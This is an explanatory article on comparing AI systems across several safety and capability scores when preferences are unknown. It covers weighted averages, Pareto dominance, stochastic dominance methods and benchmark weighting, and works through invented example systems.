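# Comparing AI systems on several safety and capability criteria when preferences are unknown

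## Several scores, no agreed weights

Evaluators of AI systems usually report several scores for each system, such as how often it completes tasks, refuses harmful requests, and answers honestly. Comparing systems on these scores is a case of multi-criteria decision making, the study of choices among options that differ in more than one respect. Most of its methods assume that someone can state how much each criterion matters. An evaluator who publishes scores for a general audience has no single set of weights to use, because readers weigh safety and capability differently. They include companies that want a capable assistant, regulators who worry about misuse, and developers who want to know where their own system stands.

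A criterion is one measured property, and a higher score on it is better unless the text says otherwise. A system's score vector is the list of its scores on all criteria. Mannion, Heintz and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI*, describe the simplest way to use score vectors, which is to list everything of interest about each AI agent, including safety, and check whether one agent is ahead on every entry. If so, that agent is better. If each of two agents is ahead on some entry, the two are incomparable, and choosing between them depends on someone's preferences.

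That somebody is the decision maker, the person or body that will choose among the systems. A utility function turns a score vector into one number that expresses the decision maker's preferences. The most common one is a weighted average,

u(v) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where the v's are the scores and the w's are the weights, non-negative numbers that sum to one and say how much each criterion counts. Given a utility function, a ranking is a matter of arithmetic. The difficulty here is that nobody has given one. The usual minimal assumption about the missing function is that it never falls when a score rises, so that a decision maker may care little about honesty but does not prefer less of it.

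### Four invented systems

The table below gives four systems and their scores on three criteria, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The numbers are invented.

| System | Task success | Refusal of harmful requests | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

A software company might care mostly about task success, a regulator about refusal, and a newsroom about honesty. If each puts a weight of 0.6 on its main concern and 0.2 on each of the other two criteria, the weighted averages are as follows, with equal weights added for comparison.

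| Weights (task success, refusal, honesty) | A | B | C | D | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.49 | A |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.51 | B |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.35 | C |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.45 | C |

A, B and C each rank first for some buyers. D never does, because B and C both beat it on all three criteria. A utility function need not be an average. A cautious buyer might judge each system by its worst score, which requires no weights and gives C 0.60, B 0.55, A 0.50 and D 0.20.

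### How far people's priorities differ

In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) argued against a single ranking for leaderboards, the public tables that order language models by their results on a shared test. One practitioner may get more use out of BERT-Large with 95% accuracy on some task, while another may get more out of the smaller BERT-Base with 90%. Because each practitioner has their own utility function, no single ranking can satisfy everyone. They proposed that leaderboards require all the statistics that matter in practice, such as model size and energy efficiency, and let users set the weights and re-rank the models.

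Many readers do not know how much weight they would give each criterion. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for inferring preferences that users typically cannot state directly. People compare or rank concrete options, and the method infers a utility function from their answers. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues demonstrated it on a traffic-regulation problem with the city of Amsterdam. However, the method needs a decision maker to answer the questions, and an evaluator writing for unknown readers does not have one.

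Surveys are one possible source of weights. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, asked a representative US sample, a group of crowdworkers and a group of AI practitioners to pick the five most important of twelve values for AI systems. In the representative sample, 76% picked safety and more than 60% picked performance. Practitioners picked both less often and fairness more often. When the survey set performance against fairness, the representative sample split almost evenly, but answers depended on the setting. Across the groups, respondents favoured performance for a medical system and fairness for a bank's loan system, so one person may need different weights for different uses. The practitioner sample was small (140 people after attention checks) and came mostly from an open call on Twitter, so the size of the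 gap between the groups is less certain than its existence.

More recently, Loakman and Lin (2026) found similar disagreement in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*. Their 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public differed significantly on every statement they rated. For example, 31% of practitioners and 4% of the public favoured training AI models on public data without the copyright holder's explicit consent. However, the questions concern attitudes to AI in general, so the answers can't be used to derive weights for refusal or honesty.

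Large majorities favor safety in the polls that come closest to measuring the trade-off between safety and capability. In a Gallup survey described in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if capabilities develop more slowly, while 9% wanted the reverse. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, covered in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% prioritized safe and responsible development and 23% prioritized staying ahead of the rest of the world. An AP-NORC poll, covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), had people rate each goal separately. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said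 the same of promoting innovation.

A majority for safety shows which criterion people think matters more, but not how much more weight it should get. It would be generous to assume that these answers about national policy carry over to the table, and that every decision maker puts more weight on refusal than on task success. Even that assumption would only narrow the choice to B and C. A's lead over B plus its lead over C equals half of the task weight minus half of the refusal weight, which is negative, so A must trail at least one of them. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 put B first, as the regulator found. Weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 also favour refusal over task success, but they put C first with 0.755, against 0.68 for A and 0.655 for B.

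### One score vector or a set of operating points

The table gives each system a single score vector, but many real systems have more than one. A developer can put a filter in front of a model to block requests that look dangerous, and can choose the filter's threshold. A strict threshold blocks more harmful requests and usually some harmless ones too, so refusal goes up and task success goes down. Each setting produces its own score vector, called an operating point, so the whole system is a set of operating points.

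Suppose A has such a threshold, the table shows A at a lax setting, and a strict setting scores (0.75, 0.75, 0.70). (This extra point is only for this example; the running table keeps one vector per system.) The strict version of A scores 0.74 with the regulator's weights, above B's 0.73, and 0.73 with equal weights, above C's 0.72. Whether A should get credit for the strict setting depends on who controls the threshold. A company that can set the threshold itself can choose the point it prefers, so to that company A is worth the largest value of u(v) over all the points in the set. To a consumer who receives A at the developer's default, A is worth only u(v) at that setting.

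Researchers also build such sets on purpose. Mannion and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn and store several policies with different trade-offs, so that its operator can switch policies when the law changes instead of retraining from scratch. *COS-DPO* (2024), a framework for fine-tuning language models on several objectives at once, describes how to score the resulting trade-offs by hypervolume. This is the volume of the region that a set of score vectors dominates, bounded by a poor reference point.

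### Measures built for sets

Hypervolume is one of many quality indicators, functions that assign a number to a set of score vectors or to a pair of sets. They come from multi-objective optimisation, the study of problems with several conflicting goals. A search algorithm for such problems typically returns a set of solutions, none of which beats another on every goal, and leaves a decision maker to choose among them later. This is sensible because, as Zintgraf and colleagues explain, the Pareto front (the options that no other option dominates) contains a best choice for every possible user as long as utility rises with every score. Judging which of two algorithms is better therefore requires comparing the sets they return.

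Direct comparison seldom settles which of two sets is better. Li, Chen and Yao (2020), in *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?*, set out the most general test for calling one set better than another. For every member of the worse set, the better set must have a member at least as good on every criterion. The better set must also have at least one member that no member of the worse set matches or beats on every criterion. For many pairs, neither set passes this test against the other. A quality indicator maps each set to a real number, so any two sets can be compared.

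Hundreds of indicators exist. Li and colleagues sort what the indicators measure into four aspects: how close a set comes to the true Pareto front, how wide a region it covers, how evenly its members lie, and how many distinct non-dominated members it has. Indicators combine these aspects differently, so the choice of indicator can decide the result. *Quality Indicators for Preference-based Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization Using a Reference Point* (Tanabe and Li, 2023) showed that changing the indicator changes the ranking of algorithms that search near a target the user has named.

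If we apply an indicator to A, B, C and D as single points, width and evenness lose their meaning, and the number of members is always one. The indicator then measures only how good each point is, which makes it a utility function. *Multi-Objective Optimization for Self-Adjusting Weighted Gradient in Machine Learning Tasks* (2015) explains that, for the hypervolume of a single solution, the reference point sets "prior inverse importances" for the objectives, so placing it works much like choosing weights.

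The decision maker's preferences also enter at a different stage. When menus are compared, the decision maker can apply preferences afterwards, by picking a dish from the winning menu. Comparing single systems leaves no later choice, so preferences have to enter earlier, through the indicator, whether or not the person who chose it thought of them as preferences.

### What a comparison can deliver

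A comparison of the four systems can produce a partial order, one number per system, or a measure of how often each system wins.

A partial order ranks only the pairs that the scores settle. In the table, it places B and C above D and leaves the other four pairs unranked. Everyone whose utility rises with the scores would agree with these rankings, but a partial order can leave many pairs unranked. *COPA* (Javaloy, Vergari and Valera, 2025) compared models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of language models, using six performance benchmarks and the cost of running each model. Of the 2,148 models, 487 each beat every other model in that group on at least one criterion, so a user with no stated preferences would face a shortlist of 487.

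Giving each system a single number ranks them all, as each row of the table of weighted averages does. An evaluator can instead try many possible weightings and report the share of them under which A, B or C comes first. This shows when different weightings favor different systems, but the shares depend on which weightings the evaluator includes and how likely each is assumed to be, and treating them all as equally likely is also a choice.

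A complete order always requires a judgment about how much each criterion matters, which the scores do not contain. System A leads B by 0.20 on task success and 0.15 on honesty, while B leads by 0.30 on refusal. Anyone who ranks A above B is claiming that A's two leads together are worth more than B's one. The table shows only the size of the leads, so the software company and the regulator accept every number in it and still reach opposite conclusions. For any two incomparable systems, either one can be made to win by putting nearly all the weight on a criterion where it leads. Ranking such a pair therefore means siding with some possible decision makers against others. Calling it a tie also requires a judgment about weights, since a tie means that the leads cancel exactly.

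Javaloy and colleagues note that vectors have no canonical total order, so the decision maker must supply one, which they call "unavoidable". It can be a utility function or an order of priority in which lower criteria only break ties on higher ones. The ranking is B, C, D, A if refusal is the top priority and A, B, C, D if task success is. The refusal-first order needs no weights, but it implies quite a strong preference, since it ranks D above A for a lead of 0.10 on refusal even though A is ahead by 0.35 on task success and 0.50 on honesty.

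In some rules, the added assumption is harder to see. The Borda score ranks the systems on each criterion separately and then averages the ranks. It looks neutral because it has no explicit weights and does not depend on the units. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applied it to results for 23 language models on a test of 57 subjects, with several metrics for each subject, and found that adding one model, Llama-2, changed the rankings near the top. Adding Llama-2 gave no new information about how well the leading models perform, but it changed the number of places between them, which the Borda score treats as the size of one model's lead over another.

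## What dominance settles without any preferences

The partial order that every decision maker can accept comes from Pareto dominance. System x dominates system y if

xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every criterion i, and xᵢ > yᵢ for at least one i.

The Pareto front consists of the systems that no other system in the comparison dominates. In the running table, B and C dominate D, but A does not, because it scores worse than D on refusal. A, B and C each have the highest score on one criterion, so no system can dominate them, and these three form the front.

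### Why every decision maker accepts the verdict

Suppose we turn D into B one score at a time, raising task success from 0.55 to 0.70, then refusal from 0.60 to 0.80, then honesty from 0.20 to 0.55. Utility never falls when a score rises, so no step lowers it, and u(B) is at least as high as u(D). If utility is a weighted average, u(B) is strictly higher whatever the weights, because B leads on all three criteria and at least one weight is positive. If B led on only one criterion and tied on the rest, a decision maker who ignored that criterion would be indifferent between B and D.

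If everyone would rank one system above another, whatever weights they give the criteria, then that system dominates the other, because when neither dominates, each wins under some weights. But this agreement covers only the listed criteria. The table omits cost, for example, and a buyer with a small budget could reasonably choose D over B if D costs a tenth as much to run. The choice of units doesn't affect dominance, which depends only on the order of the systems on each criterion. Any rescaling that keeps that order leaves dominance unchanged, which is why Javaloy and colleagues insist on order-preserving rescalings.

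### Sorting systems into successive fronts

A decision maker can look for a first choice on the front. Non-dominated sorting groups the remaining systems into further fronts. The evaluator sets the first front aside, finds the front of what is left, and repeats until no systems remain. In the running table, front 1 is A, B and C, and front 2 is D. NSGA-II, a widely used evolutionary search algorithm, sorts its candidate solutions this way to select which ones to keep.

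Every system outside front 1 is dominated by at least one system in the front before it, since otherwise it would have been in that earlier front itself. A system's front number is therefore the number of systems in the longest chain of dominance that ends with it, which roughly measures how far behind it is.

However, a system in front 2 is not necessarily worse than every system in front 1. D is in front 2 because B and C dominate it, but A does not dominate it. With weights of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05 on task success, refusal and honesty, D scores 0.575 and A scores 0.55. Reading front numbers as ranks places A above D, although some decision makers would prefer D.

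Front numbers also depend on which systems are in the comparison. Suppose a new system E scores (0.65, 0.75, 0.90). E dominates C but neither A nor B. Front 1 now contains A, B and E, while C drops to front 2 and D drops to front 3. C used to share a front with A and is now one front below it, even though neither system's scores have changed and C still has a higher equally weighted average than A. Adding a system never changes whether one existing system dominates another, because that depends only on those two systems' scores.

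### How the front grows with the number of criteria

Each added criterion gives a system another chance to avoid being beaten everywhere. To see how quickly this weakens dominance, suppose that n systems have scores on d criteria, that there are no ties, and that a system's position on one criterion says nothing about its position on another. Let M(n, d) be the expected size of the front. With one criterion there is a single best system, so M(n, 1) = 1. For more criteria,

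M(n, d) = M(1, d−1)/1 + M(2, d−1)/2 + … + M(n, d−1)/n.

This follows from ranking the systems from best to worst on the first criterion. The i-th system beats everything below it on that criterion, so only the i − 1 systems above it could dominate it. It is undominated if it belongs to the front of the first i systems on the other d − 1 criteria. That front has M(i, d−1) members on average, and each of the i systems is equally likely to be one of them, so the i-th system is undominated with probability M(i, d−1)/i. Adding these probabilities gives the expected size of the front.

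For four systems and two criteria, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.1. The table below gives further values and the share of pairs in which one system dominates the other. That share halves with each added criterion, because the dominant system must be ahead on every criterion.

| Independent criteria | Expected front, 4 systems | Expected front, 100 systems | Pairs ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
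| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.1 | 5.2 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 14.3 | 25% |
| 4 | 3.4 | 27.9 | 12.5% |
| 7 | 3.9 | 72.5 | 1.6% |

The running table, with three of four systems on the front, is about what random scores would produce.

For a fixed number of criteria d and a very large number of systems n, the size of the front grows like (log n)^(d−1)/(d−1)!, where log is the natural logarithm. This approximation is poor for comparisons of ordinary size. For 100 systems and four criteria, it gives 16.3, while the exact value is 27.9. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, found that dominance almost disappears at about 2.885 log n independent criteria, which is about 13 for 100 systems. One system beats another on all 13 criteria with probability 1/2¹³, so on average only about 1.2 of the 9,900 ordered pairs show dominance.

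Real criteria are rarely independent. Two criteria that always rank the systems in the same order act as a single criterion, but if they rank them in opposite orders, every system is on the Pareto front. *Impacts of Single-objective Landscapes on Multi-objective Optimization* (2026) found that the number of Pareto-optimal solutions falls as the correlation between objectives rises. *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes* (2012) reported the same pattern on artificial problems with precisely adjustable correlation. On similar problems, *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) found that the share of non-dominated solutions in a random population depends more on the number of objectives than on the population size.

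Javaloy and colleagues found that 487 of the 2,148 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard (23%) trade off against one another. If the seven criteria were independent, the recursion would put about 660 models on the front. The actual number is probably lower because a model that does well on one of the six performance benchmarks tends to do well on the others. Cost, the seventh criterion, pushes the number up, since larger models usually score higher but cost more to run.

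A long list of criteria therefore makes it easy for a system to be on the front, so a developer who advertises a model as Pareto-optimal on a dozen criteria may be claiming very little. Barring exact ties, adding a criterion never removes a system from the front, but it can add one. For example, if D were the cheapest of the four systems, adding cost as a criterion would put it on the front with A, B and C.

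### When the scores are estimates

So far we have treated the scores as exact, but an evaluator measures them on a finite set of test items. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) defines a model's true score on each criterion as its expected score over the whole population of benchmark data. A decision maker cares about dominance between these true score vectors, but the published table contains only estimates of them.

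Estimation error can make one system appear to dominate another when neither does. Suppose two systems have identical true scores on three criteria and the errors are independent. Each system then has an even chance of scoring higher on each criterion, so one of them appears to dominate the other with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. With two criteria, the probability is 50%.

Measurement error can also hide real dominance. Suppose the scores in the running table are the true ones and an evaluator measures each on 200 fresh test items, separately for each system. C's lead over D on task success is 0.05, and the standard error of that difference is also about 0.05. In roughly 16% of such evaluations, D would come out ahead on task success, and C would no longer appear to dominate it. B's smallest lead over D is 0.15, about three standard errors, so B would still almost always appear to dominate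 D and keep it off the front. Adding criteria makes accidental dominance rarer, but it also makes a truly dominated system more likely to look incomparable.

One remedy is to test each criterion separately, and Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) examined two versions of this in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*. Under the first, a system counts as better only if it is significantly better on every criterion, which is very conservative. The second requires a significant lead on at least one criterion and no significant deficit on any, and it produces false positives more often than its stated error rate allows.

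### Comparing whole distributions

A system's scores also vary from one data set or run to the next, and an average hides this variation. Stochastic dominance compares the full distributions of scores. With a single criterion, X stochastically dominates Y if, for every threshold, X is at least as likely as Y to score above it. Equivalently, X has at least as high an expected utility as Y under every utility function that never falls when the score rises.

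With several criteria, the two definitions can disagree. *Center-Outward q-Dominance* (van der Laag, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two criteria. The first system scores (0, 1) or (1, 0) with equal probability, and the second scores (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal probability. For any pair of thresholds, the first system is never more likely than the second to score at or below both, which is enough for weak stochastic dominance. But a buyer who needs both scores to be high gets this half the time from the second system and never from the first.

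System X strongly stochastically dominates system Y if X's expected utility is at least as high as Y's under every non-decreasing utility function. Everyone with such a utility function therefore agrees that X is at least as good as Y, and this agreement is also what makes ordinary dominance useful. Neither system in the example strongly dominates the other, since a buyer who needs only one high score prefers the first. Strong dominance also means that the two systems' outcomes can be paired so that X's outcome is at least as good as Y's on every criterion in every pair.

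Ordinary stochastic dominance is a demanding condition. When Jansen and colleagues compared eight classifiers (programs that sort data into categories) on 16 data sets, using accuracy and two other measures of prediction quality, it ordered only two of the 28 pairs.

### Generalised stochastic dominance

Generalised stochastic dominance (GSD) orders more pairs by using the sizes of differences between scores on some criteria. The evaluator first declares which criteria are cardinal, where the size of a difference is meaningful, and which are only ordinal, such as a speed rating of slow, medium or fast. The comparison is then limited to utility functions that rise with the scores and give a larger gain for a larger improvement on the cardinal criteria. X dominates Y if its utility, averaged over the data sets, is at least as high as Y's under every such function.

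There are infinitely many permitted utility functions, but only their values at the observed score vectors matter. Jansen and colleagues treat these values as the unknowns in a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Solving it finds the permitted function least favourable to X. If X's average utility is no lower than Y's even under that function, X dominates Y.

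Their significance test pools the score vectors of both classifiers, randomly splits them into two equal groups, and solves the linear program for these groups. This is repeated many times, and the difference is significant at the 5% level if the original result exceeds 95% of the reshuffled ones. Because the reshuffling simulates two classifiers with identical distributions, a significant result is evidence of a difference in the direction of dominance, which is weaker than proof of dominance.

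On the 16 data sets, gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, dominated the other seven classifiers under GSD. But the basic significance test found only one significant pair at the 5% level, and none after correction for the number of comparisons. This test has little power because the linear program returns exactly zero whenever dominance holds, so the test can't distinguish narrow dominance from clear dominance. Jansen and colleagues therefore added a minimum utility difference of 0.00001.

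With this change, they report that all seven other classifiers significantly beat a single decision tree, and that boosted trees also significantly beat four of the others. These results may overstate the evidence. With 56 ordered pairs to test, a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests, would require a result above 99.91% of the reshuffled ones. Only four comparisons, all against the single decision tree, meet that threshold. The simulations are more convincing because the true order was known. In all 12 scenarios, the GSD tests recovered it at least as well as the rule that requires a significant lead on every criterion.

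GSD's extra verdicts come from an assumption about preferences. If refusal is treated as cardinal, a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 must be worth as much as a rise from 0.80 to 0.90. A regulator who thinks the last few harmful answers matter most, or a buyer who stops caring once refusal is good enough, does not share this assumption and need not accept the verdicts. When all criteria are cardinal and any combination of scores is possible, only weighted averages remain as utility functions, and GSD reduces to Pareto dominance between average score vectors.

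The permitted functions always include weighted averages with positive weights, and A, B and C each come first under some of these averages. If the scores in the running table are averages over many data sets, GSD can order these three systems only with a minimum utility difference that excludes some of those weights.

*Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024) uses the relation to define a shortlist, the GSD-front, which contains every classifier that no other classifier strictly dominates in the GSD sense. The paper's worked example includes two classifiers, called P and Q here, with an accuracy score and a training speed on each of four data sets.

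| Classifier | Data set 1 | Data set 2 | Data set 3 | Data set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.75, slow | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast | 0.96, slow |
| Q | 0.99, slow | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast | 0.75, slow |

The Pareto front used for comparison excludes a classifier only if some rival dominates it on every data set. P and Q both stay on it, because Q wins on the first two data sets and P on the last two. GSD treats the data sets as equally likely draws, so it doesn't matter which one produced which result. If we pair P's results with Q's in reverse order, three of the four pairs are identical, and in the remaining one Q has 0.99 against P's 0.96 at the same speed. Q therefore dominates P under GSD, which excludes P.

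Jansen and colleagues prove that the GSD-front always lies inside this data-set-by-data-set Pareto front, so it can shorten the list but never add to it. Shortening the list makes sense for a buyer who doesn't know what data they will face, but a buyer whose data resemble data set 4 should still choose P.

The accompanying test checks whether a new classifier belongs on the front. It assumes that some rival is at least as good in the GSD sense, then compares the new classifier with each rival using a reshuffling test like the one above. The new classifier counts as part of the front only if the test rejects this assumption for every rival.

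### Centre-outward q-dominance

Van der Laag and colleagues relax strong stochastic dominance by leaving out the most unusual outcomes rather than by restricting the utility functions. With one criterion, we can compare two distributions by lining up their outcomes from worst to best. Outcomes on several criteria have no such order, so van der Laag and colleagues work from the centre of each distribution outward.

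The method needs many score vectors for each system, from repeated runs or different test sets. It matches each system's vectors to the same fixed grid of points inside a ball, choosing the match with the smallest total squared distance. Typical vectors are matched to points near the centre, and unusual ones to points near the edge, in the direction in which they are unusual. System X q-dominates system Y if, at every grid point within radius q of the centre, X's vector is at least as good as Y's on every criterion. A q of 0.5 covers the central half of the vectors, and a q close to 1 covers nearly all of them.

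If X dominates Y at every q below 1, it strongly stochastically dominates Y. If X dominates Y only up to some q, the two systems' outcomes can still be paired so that X's outcome is at least as good as Y's with probability at least q.

The sample test applies the same check to the observed vectors. Van der Laag and colleagues derive a sample size above which a true dominance at every q will also appear in the data with a chosen probability. This limits the risk of missing a real dominance, but not the risk of finding a false one. To rank more than two systems, they build non-dominated fronts at successively smaller values of q, then order the systems within each front by how close they are to being dominated.

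In their first experiment, they compared seven methods for tuning machine-learning models on 25 problems, once by q-dominance and once by average hypervolume. MIES had the best average rank under q-dominance, but under hypervolume it was not significantly better than random search. On one problem, MIES and another method, ParEGO, had almost the same average hypervolume (0.0400 and 0.0399), but MIES was clearly better under q-dominance. It was more likely to give very good results on that problem, with a slightly higher risk of poor ones. But q-dominance was not the more decisive measure overall, since it showed no significant differences across the 25 problems among the six methods other than random search.

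The second experiment used q-dominance inside NSGA-II on five standard test problems with added noise. On four of them, the search converged faster than when NSGA-II compared candidates by their averages or by a single evaluation. Van der Laag and colleagues present these results as illustrations and tested only a few simple alternatives. The method used 64 evaluations of every candidate, which could be expensive for a large AI system. It can't be applied to a table that has only one averaged score vector per system.

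## Choosing the criteria and putting them on a common scale

Listing the same test twice or measuring a criterion in different units can change a system's average score, but it doesn't change whether one system dominates another. An evaluator who averages scores therefore influences how much each criterion matters before assigning any weights, by choosing which tests to list and how to scale their results.

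### Near-copies of a test

With equal weights, C leads in the running example, followed by A and then B. If the evaluator adds a second test of task success and each system repeats its score from the first, task success gets half of the total weight and A leads with 0.75, against 0.69 for B and C. If the extra test measures refusal instead, B and C tie at 0.71 and A drops to 0.65. With a third refusal test, B alone would lead. In general, k copies of one test alongside m other tests get k/(k + m) of the weight in an equally weighted average.

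Some real tests are nearly copies of one another. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). For each benchmark, they estimated every model's underlying ability from the questions it passed, allowing for how hard each question is and how sharply it separates models. Among the 134 models with complete data, a single factor explained 47% of the variation in these abilities, and three factors explained 77%. They interpret the three as refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

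Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively, at about −0.7, with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. A third refusal test, AHB, belongs with the first two. An equally weighted average of all eight benchmarks therefore rewards strict refusal on three benchmarks and penalises it on one, so a developer might raise the average just by making a model refuse more requests of every kind.

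Capability tests overlap even more. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten capability benchmarks. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) also found that a few factors captured most of the structure in the results of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. *BenchScope* (2026) lists several other studies with the same pattern. If an evaluator averages ten such benchmarks with one honesty test, honesty gets one eleventh of the weight, and most of the rest goes to a single general capability.

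However, a high correlation between two tests does not prove that one is unnecessary. Task success and honesty could rise together because well-funded developers work on both, and a buyer might still value each for its own sake. Such a buyer has good reason to give the two together more weight than a single criterion.

### Sharing weight among similar tests

Two separate tests of refusal measure it more precisely than one, so deleting near-copies, the simplest repair, loses evidence. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, keep every test and divide weight among similar ones. The evaluator supplies a distance between each pair of tests, and a weighting function assigns the tests weights that sum to one. For one test of task success, one of honesty and two identical tests of refusal, the weights would be 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which restores the original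 ranking in the running table.

Tests that are similar but not identical are harder to handle. Berriaud and Wattenhofer require every test to get some weight, tests in symmetrical positions to get the same weight, and nearly identical tests to get nearly the same weight. Moving a test slightly should change the weights only slightly, and adding a near-copy should affect only the tests close to it.

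They also had to give up a requirement that seemed equally natural: a tight cluster of tests should together get the weight of a single test in the same place. Under this requirement, if there is one isolated test and a cluster of three, the isolated test gets 1/2 and the cluster gets 1/2. If the three are equally far apart, each gets 1/6. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, the same reasoning applies within the cluster, so the third gets 1/4 and the other two get 1/8 each. These weights stay the same if the whole cluster shrinks until all three tests are almost identical, although almost identical tests should have almost equal weights.

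Berriaud and Wattenhofer constructed functions that meet the remaining requirements when the tests are points in Euclidean space. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) extends the approach to arbitrary distances. The method links each pair of tests that are closer than a given radius, derives weights from the resulting network, and averages these weights over a range of radii.

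The evaluator has to choose how to measure distance, and different choices can produce different clusters. Do-Not-Answer is nominally a test of refusal, but in the analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues it grouped with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rather than with HarmBench. A distance based on the tests' subject matter would probably put it next to HarmBench, while one based on models' scores would put it next to TruthfulQA. Even when the clusters are clear, weighting them equally is a judgement about what matters.

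### Balance of Benchmarks

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tried weight sharing on real results. They gathered 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, covering only 10.3% of the possible pairs of configuration and benchmark. For each benchmark, their method fits a curve that gives the expected score at each level of ability, so easy and hard tests can inform the same estimate of a model's ability.

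An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, converts the description of each benchmark into a vector. The distance dᵢⱼ between benchmarks i and j is the angle between their vectors. The weight of benchmark i is then

vᵢ = (1/ρᵢ) / (1/ρ₁ + … + 1/ρₙ), where ρᵢ = Σⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2h²).

The quantity ρᵢ measures how crowded the neighbourhood of benchmark i is, counting the benchmark itself. An isolated benchmark has a ρ of 1, while five identical ones each have a ρ of 5, so each gets a fifth of the weight of an isolated one. The constant h determines how close two descriptions must be to count as neighbours, and Lin and Lin set it to a quarter of the median distance.

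The method was tested on eight benchmarks, one at a time, by adding four exact copies of the benchmark and recomputing the ranking. Models moved by 1.95 places on average when all benchmarks had equal weight. With the new weights, they moved by 0.63 places, or 0.96 when the copies had reworded descriptions. Some shifts were much larger than average, and one model moved 44 places even when the copies were exact.

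The advantage disappeared when the copies had results for only a quarter of the models that had taken the original test. Models then moved an average of 0.76 places, against 0.68 with equal weights. The five identical listings together get the weight of one test, so if a model has a result only for the original, that test counts for a fifth of its intended weight. Lin and Lin solved this by computing the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks it has results for. This reduced the average movement to 0.15 places, and the revised method beat equal weights in all 88 scenarios they tried.

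Third parties had also measured thirteen of the benchmarks again, which is a more natural kind of duplication. Adding their results raised the share of weight on those benchmarks from 33.8% to 44.1% under equal weights, but only from 33.7% to 35.9% under the revised method.

Sharing weight did not clearly improve predictions. When Lin and Lin held some benchmarks back and predicted how models would rank on them, the original version of their weights did about as well as equal weights. Using all the benchmarks instead of a curated set of ten raised the rank correlation from 0.804 to 0.839 in their stricter comparison, but equal weights gained about as much. In a separate collection of tests, those with similar descriptions did not clearly have similar results after Lin and Lin removed the effect of general ability. Their results are good evidence that an evaluator can keep many tests without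 rewarding repetition, but much weaker evidence that the weights reflect how much distinct information each test provides.

### Safety scores that track capability

A test labelled safety can also overlap with one labelled capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. They rescaled the scores on each of twelve capability benchmarks to have mean 0 and variance 1, then extracted the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of scores that varies most across the models. This component served as their capability score and captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. They then computed its rank correlation with each safety benchmark.

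| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

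The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so the first three safety benchmarks correlated with capability about as strongly as the capability benchmarks did with each other. The correlation also depended on the metric used. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy on a general knowledge test, while root-mean-square calibration error, another common measure, had a correlation of only 0.20.

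An evaluator who used TruthfulQA for the honesty column could come close to counting capability twice, much like adding the second test of task success that put A first. This would mislead readers who take the column as evidence of safety beyond what capability alone brings. A buyer who only wants correct answers may not mind, because a more capable model gives more of them.

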